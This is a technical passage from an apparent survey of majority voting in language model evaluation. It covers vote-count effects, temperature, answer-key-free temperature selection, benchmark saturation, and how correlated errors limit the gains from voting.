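Three votes score higher than one, but 11 score slightly lower than one, and a very large number score 10 points lower. Going from one vote to three gains 4.3 points on the easy questions and loses 1.9 on the hard ones. Going from three to five gains only 1.2 points and loses 1.4, because accuracy on the easy questions is already close to 100%, while accuracy on the hard ones can still drop much further.

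In the formula given with Condorcet's theorem for the effect of adding two votes, each further pair brings in another factor of p(1 − p). This factor is 0.09 for p = 0.9 and 0.24 for p = 0.4, so with each pair the gain on the easy questions shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 relative to the loss on the hard ones. Overall accuracy eventually falls whenever p is closer to 0.5 on the hard questions than on the easy ones. It rises first only if the first two extra votes gain more on the easy questions than they lose on the hard ones.

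Accuracy can instead fall first and then rise if p is closer to 0.5 on the easy questions than on the hard ones. Suppose p is 0.65 on 40% of the questions and 0.1 on the other 60%. Accuracy then falls from 0.320 with one vote to 0.304 with three, because voting quickly removes the rare correct answers on the hard questions. It recovers to 0.322 with seven votes and keeps rising toward 0.400. An evaluator who tried only three votes would conclude that voting does not work on this benchmark.

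A flat stretch of the curve can be just as misleading. In the table, accuracy changes by only 0.2 points between three and five votes, so an evaluator who stopped there might report that the vote had levelled off at 0.72, when the true limit is 12 points lower. The curve is flat there because the gains and losses happen to cancel, which the evaluator could see only by looking at the results for individual questions.

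Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, gave the first analysis of this rise and fall for language models. They called a question easy if an unlimited number of votes would get it right and hard if it would not, and they studied the same kind of two-level benchmark as in the table. If α is the share of easy questions, p₁ the success probability on them and p₂ the success probability on the hard ones, the best number of votes is approximately

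k* = 2 · ln[(α/(1 − α)) · (2p₁ − 1)/(1 − 2p₂)] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂)/(p₁(1 − p₁))].

For the benchmark in the table, the formula puts the peak at about 3.7 votes, and the best odd number of votes is three. The formula is correct, but the conditions printed in the paper's general theorem are wrong for this example, because they imply that accuracy would keep rising with more votes.

Chen and colleagues also found the pattern in real data. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 500 claims from AVERITEC, a fact-checking benchmark with four possible verdicts for each claim. As the number of votes increased from 2 to 1,000, accuracy rose and then fell. The model gave the correct verdict 67% of the time on one easy claim and 34% of the time on one hard claim, where it gave a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time. Ten replies to the hard claim would have a 98% chance of including the correct verdict, but a vote over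 100 replies would return it at most about 6% of the time.

They fitted a curve to the accuracy at six vote counts between 2 and 100, and it closely predicted the accuracy at other counts. This works because the mix of easy and hard questions determines the whole curve, and a moderate number of replies is enough to estimate that mix. The best number of votes is therefore specific to a given model and benchmark. In the formula, the peak moves to a larger k as the share of easy questions grows.

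A more recent case comes from language models that grade other models' work. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether a research report or a record of a coding session met one stated requirement, and compared each yes-or-no decision with a human label. They ran six judges nine times each on a fifth of the benchmark. Compared with a single vote on the coding tasks, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 0.6 points higher with three votes but 3.6 points lower with nine.

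Peng and colleagues then divided this judge's coding decisions by how often its nine runs were right. On the 80.2% that it got right more often than not, voting soon brought accuracy close to 100%. On the other 19.8%, accuracy fell steadily:

| Votes | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the harder 19.8% of decisions | 10.5% | 6.5% | 4.4% | 2.4% | 0.0% |

The final zero is true by definition. This group contains only decisions that were right in fewer than half of their nine runs, so a vote over those runs must be wrong. A decline is what Condorcet's theorem predicts for questions with a success probability below one half. With fresh runs, the decline would probably be slower, because a decision that was right in four of nine runs may have a success probability above one half.

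These decisions also don't fully explain the size of the overall fall. One vote was right on 10.5% of a group that makes up 19.8% of the decisions, so losing all of those successes lowers ordinary accuracy by only 2.1 points. The overall score fell by more because it is a balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accuracy on requirements that the work met and accuracy on those it failed. Only 145 of the 843 coding decisions are failures, so a mistake on one of them lowers the score much more than a mistake on a requirement that was met.

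The other five judges gained 0.6 to 4.0 points from nine votes on the same coding tasks, and all six gained slightly on the research reports. Large falls seem uncommon elsewhere too. On 14 older sets of replies with three or more answer options per question, Gui and colleagues found that going from 9 votes to 17 changed average accuracy by between −0.22 and +3.33 points.

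## How temperature changes the vote

The modal ceiling depends on the sampling settings as well as on the model, and temperature is the main one. At each step a model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. If z_i is the logit of token i, the software draws that token with probability

p_i(T) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T),

where T is the temperature. This is the softmax function. At T = 1 it gives the model's own probabilities. At any other temperature, the result is the same as raising each of those probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. As T approaches 0, the most probable token takes all of the probability, which is greedy decoding. As T grows, all tokens become equally likely.

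### Answers without reasoning

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token and writes no reasoning. At T = 1, it gives the three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The last column of the table uses Hoeffding's bound to give a number of replies large enough to guarantee a 95% chance that the vote returns option 1.

| Temperature | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Gap between top two | Sufficient replies |
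|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 42 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 185 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 842 |

The options keep the same order of probability at every temperature, because raising probabilities to a positive power cannot reorder them. The mode is therefore always the greedy answer, and an unlimited vote scores no higher than greedy decoding. If option 1 is correct, voting improves on a single sampled answer, which is right only half the time at T = 1, but it does so only by removing the randomness that sampling added, which a single greedy reply avoids.

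This holds exactly only if each answer corresponds to one token. If "B" and "b" are separate tokens that both count as option B, their probabilities add up, and changing the temperature can then change the options' ranking. An evaluator can also get varied answers from such a model by changing the prompt, for example by shuffling the options.

### Answers after reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, many replies can end in the same answer, and temperature can change which answer is most likely. Suppose a model starts along path A with probability 0.6 or path B with probability 0.4. Path A leads to answer X with probability 0.55 and to Y with probability 0.45. Path B always leads to Y.

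Greedy decoding takes path A and then gives answer X. At T = 1, a sampled reply gives X with probability 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 and Y with probability 0.67, so the vote returns Y. At other temperatures, the softmax formula applies separately to the choice of path and the choice of answer.

| Temperature | Path A | X, given path A | X overall | Y overall | Unlimited vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | X |
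| 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.42 | X |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.59 | Y |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Y |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | Y |

The modal answer switches from X to Y at a temperature of about 0.33. If Y is correct, a vote over many samples fails on this question below that temperature and succeeds above it. A five-sample vote is right 36% of the time at T = 0.25, which is worse than a single answer, and 80% of the time at T = 1. Temperature can therefore change both the modal ceiling and how quickly the vote approaches it.

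The switch happens because temperature acts on one token at a time. Of the three possible complete replies, B followed by Y is the most probable, at 0.40. Greedy decoding never produces it, because A is more probable at the first step, and a low temperature makes A more probable still. Sampling at T = 0.25 raises each token's probability to the fourth power, which leaves Y with 42% of the total. Raising the probabilities of complete replies to the fourth power would give Y 72%. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the two procedures differ in general. Low temperatures favour a token with several improbable continuations over one with a few probable continuations. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a separate paper with the same main title, demonstrates this with two-token replies similar to these.

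But if X is the correct answer, raising the temperature from T = 0.25 to T = 1 turns a success into a failure. A higher temperature improves the score on a whole benchmark only if correct answers tend to be the ones that many lines of reasoning reach. Wang and colleagues hypothesized in 2022 that they are.

### How accuracy varies with temperature

Wang and colleagues ran the first test of this kind, using PaLM-540B on GSM8K. They varied the temperature and two settings that exclude improbable tokens from sampling, and concluded that voting worked well across all the values they tried. Their main experiments used a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model. PaLM-540B was very large, but it predates models trained specifically to reason.

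Later work found that temperature matters more than this suggests. In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the temperature in steps of 0.1 on mathematics questions. Single-sample accuracy fell as the temperature rose, while the accuracy of a vote over many samples increased, often up to about T = 1. With fewer samples, the best temperature was lower.

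The path example would produce this pattern if correct answers usually have more routes leading to them. Higher temperatures make each reply less reliable but improve the mode on some questions. They also shrink the gap between the leading answers, so a vote over few samples can fail to show the improvement. Li and colleagues suggest that the best value may be near 1 because developers usually train models at that temperature, but did not test this.

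Their measure of the large vote is only approximate, because they treated the vote as converged once adding five samples left the number of questions answered correctly unchanged. Accuracy can also level off temporarily before it reaches the modal ceiling. Their models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, sampled 256 replies to each of 200 MATH problems at each temperature. For a fixed number of votes, accuracy rose with temperature to a single peak and then fell. The best temperature increased with the number of votes, but changed only slowly beyond 32 votes. Across 13 models, with 128 votes per problem, accuracy at a fixed temperature of 0.1 was on average 8.6 points lower than at each model's best temperature. The average loss was 0.8 points at 0.7 and 7.2 points at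 1.1.

The best temperature also depended on training. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, it was lowest for the base model, higher for the version trained to follow instructions, and highest for the version trained on mathematics. Du and colleagues recommend 0.5 to 0.7 for general-purpose models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models trained on the task. The lower range seems inconsistent with Li and colleagues' figure of about 1, since many of their models were also general-purpose. The two papers agree that the best temperature rises with the number of samples, but an evaluator should not assume that either paper's numbers apply to a new model. The models Du and colleagues tested on MATH were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

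Accuracy falls at high temperatures because a real model samples from tens of thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point. Du and colleagues simulated a vocabulary with ten suitable tokens and 30,000 unsuitable ones whose logits were about 10 lower. If the ten suitable tokens have equal logits, the chance of drawing an unsuitable one is 0.0006% at T = 0.5, 0.19% at T = 0.7, 12% at T = 1 and 79% at T = 1.5.

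Errors also lead to more errors. In the simulation, an unsuitable token raises the error rate from p to 1 − (1 − p)², so three in a row raise a 10% rate to 19%, then 34%, then 57%. A suitable token lowers the rate again, though never below its starting value. At moderate temperatures the simulated model usually recovers, but above some temperature it produces mostly nonsense. Such replies either scatter their votes over many answers or contain no readable answer.

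In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) drew about 1,500 replies per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four models of up to 20 billion parameters. On almost every question, the chance of a correct reply had a single peak across temperatures. At T = 0 that chance is either 0 or 1, because greedy decoding always gives the same answer. If it starts at 1, it falls as the temperature rises, and if it starts at 0, it rises to a peak and then falls.

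Many of the questions that greedy decoding (T = 0) always failed were easy ones, with a high success rate just above T = 0. On those questions, a vote at a low temperature succeeds whenever the success rate is above one half. Orly and colleagues measured coverage rather than votes, so their data do not show how often a wrong answer would win on the harder questions.

*Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) reports that temperature affected the accuracy and variety of individual replies but rarely changed the answer that the vote returned. This is compatible with the path example, in which X and Y trade places only because their probabilities are fairly close. When one answer leads by a wide margin, a moderate change in temperature mostly changes how many samples the vote needs. How far temperature moves the ceiling on a benchmark depends on how many of its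 questions have a close vote, which differs between models.

### Choosing a temperature without an answer key

Trying several temperatures on the test questions and keeping the best one uses the answer key, which makes the reported score too optimistic. Du and colleagues' method, TURN (Turning Point Temperature Selection), avoids this by looking for the temperature at which replies start to break down. It measures the entropy of the model's next-token distribution,

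H = −Σ p_i log p_i,

which is low when one token dominates and high when many tokens are about equally likely. The method has five steps:

1. Pick a question at random and generate one reply at each candidate temperature, for example 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
2. Compute the average entropy per token in each reply.
3. Repeat with more randomly chosen questions and average the results at each temperature.
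4. Take the logarithm of the average entropy and plot it against temperature.
5. Choose the lowest temperature at which this curve starts to bend upwards, meaning that its second derivative becomes positive.

Du and colleagues call this temperature the entropy turning point. Entropy rises slowly below it and faster than exponentially above it. They take the faster growth as a sign that reply quality is collapsing.

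Entropy rises sharply at high temperatures mostly because of what the model has already written. Once a reply contains unsuitable tokens, the model becomes much less certain about what should follow. The softmax formula also flattens the probabilities at high temperatures, even if the text stays the same, but this explains little of the rise. When the model was given its own greedy reply, the entropy stayed low even at higher temperatures.

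For 12 of the 13 models on MATH, TURN chose a temperature inside the best range that Du and colleagues found by testing temperatures against the answer key. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B, where it chose 0.6 instead of 0.3 and lost one point. They tested how many random draws TURN needs on one model, and forty were enough for a stable choice. The average loss was about 0.3 points, compared with 0.8 for a fixed temperature of 0.7. On 200 problems, that difference is one problem. The larger benefit is avoiding a bad temperature, and an evaluator who used 0.7 would have got most of that benefit. Entropy also does not directly measure whether an answer is correct, so TURN can find the temperature at which replies break down but cannot detect a question on which a higher temperature makes a wrong answer the most common one.

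Li and colleagues instead adjust the temperature for each question. Their method draws five replies and measures the gap between the shares of the two leading answers. If the gap is large, it raises the temperature by 0.1 to look for a better distribution. If the gap is small, it lowers the temperature by 0.1 so that a winner emerges sooner. It checks the gap again halfway through the sampling budget, and the final vote counts all the replies.

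For a budget of N replies, the threshold between a small and a large gap is 1.16/√N, or about 0.18 for 40 replies. Li and colleagues derived it from a statistical test with a 5% error rate, but they assumed that the two vote counts vary independently. They don't, because each reply can vote for only one answer. When there are only two competing answers and they are about equally likely, the true error rate is about 12%.

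The table shows some of their results with 40 replies per question. The averages are over ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, and the adjusted votes start at these temperatures.

| Model and benchmark | Average, fixed temperature | Average, adjusted temperature | Best fixed temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 72.2% | 74.1% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 22.1% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
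| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 91.4% | 91.7% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH | 66.9% | 67.2% | 67.7% |

For the Llama model, the best fixed temperature beats the average one by more than six points, and the adjustment recovers less than a third of that difference. For the Qwen model, temperature hardly matters. If an evaluator compared the two models at one shared temperature, the choice of temperature could shift the gap between them by several points.

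### Reasoning models and fixed temperatures

There is less evidence on models trained to write long reasoning, and most of it compares greedy decoding with only one other temperature. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 judge other models' text. For both, a vote over three runs was more accurate than the best of the three, and accuracy dropped when sampling was turned off.

Greedy decoding can be an unusually poor baseline for reasoning models because they can get stuck in loops. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B with its weights compressed to two bits each. Moving from greedy decoding to T = 0.6 raised accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0% without voting. The share of replies containing loops fell from 28.8% to 18.0%, and the share that hit the length limit fell from 26.2% to 13.2%. This compression probably makes loops more common, so the effect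 may be smaller in the original model. The same change did not help a compressed Qwen3-8B, which looped almost every time at both settings.

Comparing a greedy answer with a vote can therefore credit voting with a gain that comes from sampling. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores of 64.5% for greedy decoding and 71.8% for a vote of four, across three reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters. The greedy scores come from an earlier paper, and no single-sample accuracy is given at the voting temperature, so readers cannot tell how much of the 7.3-point gain came from voting.

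The gain can also be close to zero. *SecLog-Bench* (2026) tests models on identifying the stage of a cyberattack from log files. Compared with a single answer at T = 0, voting over one, three or five answers at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7 raised Qwen3-8B's score by at most 1.85 points and did not raise Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's. Neither model scored above 25%. With five votes, both models scored higher at T = 0.7 than at T = 0.3, but five votes may be too few to show a change in the mode.

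Evaluators cannot repeat these experiments with many current models. For Claude Fable 5, the temperature must be 1.0 or left unset, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page. According to an error message reproduced in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one GPT-5 model supports only the default temperature of 1. Users in another thread there, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, found that OpenAI's reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, although GPT-5.2 accepts them when its reasoning is off. Reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, according to OpenAI's *gpt 6 astra* page. If the same rule applies to them, evaluators cannot choose their temperature.

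An evaluator can't get a greedy score for such a model or run TURN on it, but can still compare a vote with single-sample accuracy under the same settings, which isolates the effect of voting. A fixed temperature of 1 is close to the best value that Li and colleagues found for large votes. But their models had at most 8 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence that 1 is the best setting for a much larger reasoning model.

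### Other sources of varied answers

Beam search, another way to get different replies, keeps several of the most probable partial replies at each step and extends them. When Wang and colleagues tried it on AQuA with UL2-20B, a vote over ten replies scored 21.2%, against 25.3% for ten sampled replies. Beam search tends to return similar replies, so its votes add less information.

Rewriting the prompt helped only a little. With LaMDA-137B on GSM8K, voting over three greedy answers, each generated with a different set of worked examples, scored 1.5 points higher than a single greedy answer. Reordering the examples gained slightly more.

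Voting also helped LaMDA much less when the prompt led it to write bare equations instead of sentences, raising its accuracy only from 5.0% to 6.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the shorter text, which leaves fewer places where replies can diverge. LaMDA was also much worse at the task when it wrote equations, so length may not be the whole reason.

Evaluators can also mix temperatures. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, drew 1,024 replies per question at each temperature from four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy hardly changed with temperature, but different temperatures produced correct answers to different hard questions. One competition problem had two correct replies at T = 0.7 and none at T = 0.9. That difference could be luck, since at a success rate of 2 in 1,024, a set of 1,024 replies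 contains no correct ones about 14% of the time.

Even if such differences are real, they raise coverage but not the majority-vote score, because an answer that appears twice in 1,024 replies will almost never win the vote. Orly and colleagues found that even for coverage, the best mix of temperatures was only slightly better than a single temperature chosen to suit the number of samples.

Length conditioning, the method that Parascandolo and colleagues introduced in October 2026, takes the replies as they are and changes how much each one counts. Long reasoning is more often wrong than short reasoning, perhaps because a model that gets stuck keeps writing. They therefore give each reply a weight of

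w = 1 / (1 + exp(−w₁ℓ − w₀)),

where ℓ is the length of the reply in standard deviations above or below average. The average and standard deviation come from the replies to the first question. The method starts with w₀ = 0 and w₁ = −1, values at which a reply one standard deviation shorter than average would count about 2.7 times as much as one that is one standard deviation longer. On each question, it first takes a plain vote, treats the winner as correct and adjusts w₀ and w₁ to match. It then uses the adjusted values to weight the votes on that same question. It never sees the answer key.

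With many samples, this weighted vote settles on the answer with the highest product of probability and average weight, which may not be the mode. Suppose a wrong answer has probability 0.40 and an average weight of 0.4, while the correct answer has probability 0.35 and an average weight of 0.6. The plain vote picks the wrong answer, but the weighted vote picks the correct one by 0.21 to 0.16. The weighted vote can therefore exceed the modal ceiling at the same temperature, but it can also fall below that ceiling if the correct answer usually takes longer to reach.

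Averaged over several models and benchmarks, length conditioning scored 58.9% with 16 replies, against 57.1% for the plain vote, and 73.7% with four replies, against 71.8%. With ten replies from small models not trained for long reasoning, it scored 62.4% against 56.7%. Parascandolo and colleagues copied the plain-vote scores in the 16-reply and ten-reply comparisons from other papers, so part of those gains may come from differences in the replies or in how the answers were extracted. On 15 competition problems from 2025, however, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus scored 79.4% with length conditioning and 93.3% with a plain vote of four.

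## Benchmarks that a model has almost solved

A model that answers 97% of a benchmark's questions correctly can gain at most three percentage points from voting. The difference between its single-sample accuracy and the highest attainable score is its headroom. When little headroom remains, the benchmark is saturated for that model.

Saturation depends on the model as well as the benchmark. Developers report no scores for recent models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 MATH problems, or on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Yet Indian models' strongest reported results are on these benchmarks, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). Developers may also leave out a score for reasons other than saturation, such as cost.

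*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models score near the observed ceiling and too close together to separate statistically. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, seems to meet both conditions. On Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page, GPT-6 Astra leads with 96.3% and Gemini 3.8 Flash has 95.3%, a difference of about two questions. Vals AI, a testing company, no longer runs the benchmark on new models (*GPQA Diamond*, 2026).

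The best models have probably reached the same point on AIME, a US mathematics competition that supplies 30 problems per year to recent benchmarks. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 99.8% on the 2026 USAMO, the harder olympiad for which AIME is a qualifying exam.

Voting may add little to a score that is already high, for three reasons. The model may make too few errors for any method to raise the score much. It may make the same errors in almost every sample, so the majority answer is wrong too. Or some of the answers marked wrong may be right, and the answer key wrong.

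### Scattered errors and repeated errors

Suppose two models each have a single-sample accuracy of 96% on 100 questions with two possible answers. Model A always misses the same four questions. Model B has a 4% chance of missing each question on every sample. A majority vote over five samples leaves Model A at 96% but raises Model B to 99.9%.

Both models have four points of headroom, but Model A gives the same answer in all five samples on every question, while Model B does so on only about 82% of them.

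The headroom-normalised gain expresses the effect of voting as a share of the possible improvement:

(maj@k − single-sample accuracy) / (highest attainable score − single-sample accuracy).

The fraction of the possible gain that voting achieves is 0 for Model A and about 0.98 for Model B. If the highest attainable score is 100%, this fraction is also the net share of errors that voting removes. In the 2022 results, voting raised PaLM-540B's score on GSM8K by almost 18 points, which removed 41% of its greedy errors. It raised code-davinci-002's score on Coinflip by only half a point, but that removed 50% of its errors. The second percentage is much less certain because code-davinci-002 was already 99% accurate and made few errors.

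### Five votes on a law school test

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Each model answered every question five times, and Ku compared the majority vote with the first answer. The main test had 77 questions and appeared after every model's training data ended, so no model could have memorised it.

GPT-5 scored 97.4% both with one answer and with a majority vote over five, and its five answers were unanimous on 97.4% of the questions. DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, rose from 51.9% to 55.8% with voting and was unanimous on only 22.1%. The test has 77 questions, so each is worth 1.3 points. Voting corrected the small model's answers on ten questions but made them wrong on seven others, and chance could easily produce a net gain of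 three.

Ku repeated the test on 1,037 questions from ten older LSATs. The headroom column below shows the net gain divided by the number of questions that the first answer got wrong.

| Model | First answer | Vote of five | Questions gained / lost | Share of headroom | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 99.0% | 18 / 0 | 64% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6% | 98.6% | 14 / 3 | 44% | 93.7% |
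| Claude Opus 4 | 97.1% | 98.0% | 13 / 4 | 30% | 91.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 94.5% | 94.9% | 11 / 7 | 7% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 58.7% | 62.6% | 98 / 58 | 9% | 35.3% |

Voting gives the small model the largest raw gain but removes only 9% of its errors. The model's answers vary a lot, but on many questions the most common answer is wrong, so voting also replaces some correct first answers with wrong ones.

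Ku concludes that the strongest models' errors are deterministic, meaning that they recur in all five samples. The larger test doesn't support this for GPT-5. The model's first answer was wrong on 28 questions, and the vote corrected 18 of them, so those 18 errors cannot have recurred in every sample, though the other ten may have.

The gain from voting also depends on the baseline here. In a separate run with one answer per question, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, which is 12 errors. Compared with that run, the vote gains only two questions, or 17% of the headroom. Gemini 2.5 Pro's separate run scored 98.6%, the same as its vote. GPT-5's two single-answer scores differ by 16 questions, which is more than random sampling would usually produce for a model this consistent, so some other condition may have changed between the runs. The average of all five samples would have been a steadier baseline than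 the first sample alone.

### High agreement without high accuracy

A model can give the same answer repeatedly on a task that it is far from mastering. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, Frohn (2026) had models grade 900 conversations in which high school students explained their mathematical reasoning. For each conversation, the models decided whether the student had met each of two or three criteria. Frohn treated the majority verdict of three trained human raters as correct.

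The table shows agreement as kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The models ran at a temperature of 1 with reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

| Model | Seven calls with each other | One call with humans | Vote of seven with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.887 | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.903 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.942 | 0.701 | 0.714 |
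| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.966 | 0.713 | 0.720 |

Each of the four models gave repeated ratings that agreed with each other much more than with the human ratings. GPT-5.4 was more consistent than the smaller Nano but less accurate. Going from one vote to seven produced no significant gain for the models as a group, although they had plenty of room to improve. The models seem to apply the grading criteria consistently but sometimes differently from the human raters, and more votes cannot remove that difference.

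Some of the disagreement may come from the human scores. Kappa between raters ranged from 0.66 to 0.91 across the seven criteria, so even trained people often disagreed on some of them.

If the seven-vote score were compared with a greedy baseline, most of the apparent gain would again come from sampling. GPT-5.4 Nano's kappa with the humans was 0.564 at a temperature of 0, almost 0.20 below its seven-vote score, and voting accounts for 0.011 of that difference.

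Refusals can also hide a model's accuracy. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead of passing the questions to an older model. Voting could recover many of those points if the model refuses the questions only sometimes, because a refusal usually doesn't count as a vote and one correct reply could decide the result. It cannot recover points on questions the model refuses every time.

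### The same model with reasoning on and off

Strong reasoning models might gain little from voting because they have few errors left, or because reasoning makes their errors more alike. Comparing different models cannot easily separate these explanations, since the models also differ in size and training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by testing Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. Both models answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times in each mode.

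To measure how alike the errors were, Althoubi used a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the same question match. If a question has n wrong answers and n_a of them give the particular answer a, the index is

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)], summed over the different wrong answers.

Suppose six of eight replies are wrong. Four of the six give the same answer, and the other two each give a different one. The index is then (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4. It would be 1 if all six matched and 0 if they all differed. Althoubi averaged the index over questions with at least two wrong replies.

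The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B. AMC is an easier mathematics competition than AIME, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. The last two columns show the share of questions on which fewer than half of the replies were right.

| Benchmark | Collision, reasoning on | Collision, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, on | Mostly wrong, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.487 | 0.297 | 3.0% | 11.8% |
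| AIME | 0.193 | 0.096 | 13.9% | 78.7% |
| AMC | 0.594 | 0.163 | 4.8% | 31.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.744 | 0.609 | 27.3% | 38.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.771 | 0.590 | 11.4% | 18.6% |

Reasoning made wrong answers more alike on all five benchmarks, and it did the same with Qwen3-8B. Some of the ten differences are small enough to be chance, but all are in the same direction. They could also arise because reasoning solves the easier questions, which changes the set of questions that still have wrong answers. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions where both modes made at least two errors. One of the ten comparisons then had too few questions, but in the other nine, wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning on.

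Althoubi also counted the distinct answers in each mode. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B gave 339 with reasoning on and 522 with it off. The count is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer errors will give fewer different wrong answers even if its errors are just as scattered.

More similar errors should make voting less effective, but reasoning also leaves fewer questions on which the similarity matters. When at least half of the replies are right, the correct answer almost always wins, however the errors are spread. Althoubi calls the questions where fewer than half are right the "danger zone". Averaged over both models and all five benchmarks, this zone covered 13.6% of questions with reasoning on and 36.9% with it off. It includes questions that the model never gets right, which voting cannot correct.

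When one to three of the eight replies were right, majority voting picked the correct answer 9.8% of the time for the study's four reasoning models and 14.4% of the time for the other four models. This difference could be due to chance, because reasoning models make so few errors that there were not enough of these questions to rule it out.

The effect on the benchmark score depends on how one measures it. The table gives MATH-500 results, including averages over models from two other families.

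| Model | One answer | Vote of eight | Gain | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.948 | 0.964 | 0.016 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.844 | 0.894 | 0.050 | 0.321 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 0.958 | 0.970 | 0.012 | 0.286 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 0.854 | 0.898 | 0.044 | 0.301 |
| Average of four reasoning models | 0.957 | 0.968 | 0.011 | 0.250 |
| Average of four non-reasoning models | 0.863 | 0.898 | 0.035 | 0.249 |

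As a share of the headroom, the gains from voting are almost equal for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The raw gain is about three times as large for non-reasoning models, at 0.035 compared with 0.011. An earlier version of the paper presented this threefold difference as a finding, but Althoubi withdrew that finding after dividing the gains by the headroom.

The two averages match more closely than the data can support. The individual shares range from 0.167 to 0.321, and the lowest comes from a net gain of three questions in 500. The "one answer" column also comes from a single run. If we use the average accuracy of all eight samples as the baseline, the shares become 0.21 for reasoning models and 0.23 for the others, so the conclusion holds.

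Across the other four benchmarks, the gains were smaller than a quarter of the headroom, at 16.3% for the reasoning models and 9.1% for the others. Weighting the votes by measures of the model's confidence did not significantly improve these results.

### Whether voting is losing its edge

Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, argues that voting has become wasteful as models improve and may even worsen results on problems they already solve. On MATH-500, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% with one answer, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. Loo describes the increase from one answer to 15 as a gain of only 1.6 points for about 15 times as many tokens.

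The same result amounts to removing four fifths of the model's errors, and three samples remove three fifths. That is a larger share than any model in Althoubi's study achieved on this benchmark. But the two results are not directly comparable, because Loo had a second model read the replies and choose the most consistent answer. Some of the gain may come from that model detecting mistakes, which counting answers cannot do.

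Loo's other model, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gained 0.4 points with 20 samples on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. That gain is one question out of 250. On MATH-500, the model's accuracy peaked at about ten samples and fell slightly after 15. Loo suggests that extra samples occasionally introduce wrong answers to problems the model had already solved.

That explanation doesn't apply to a plain majority vote, which loses accuracy on questions where the most common answer is wrong, not on questions the model has already solved. The decline in Loo's experiment could also come from the second model's choices or from chance.

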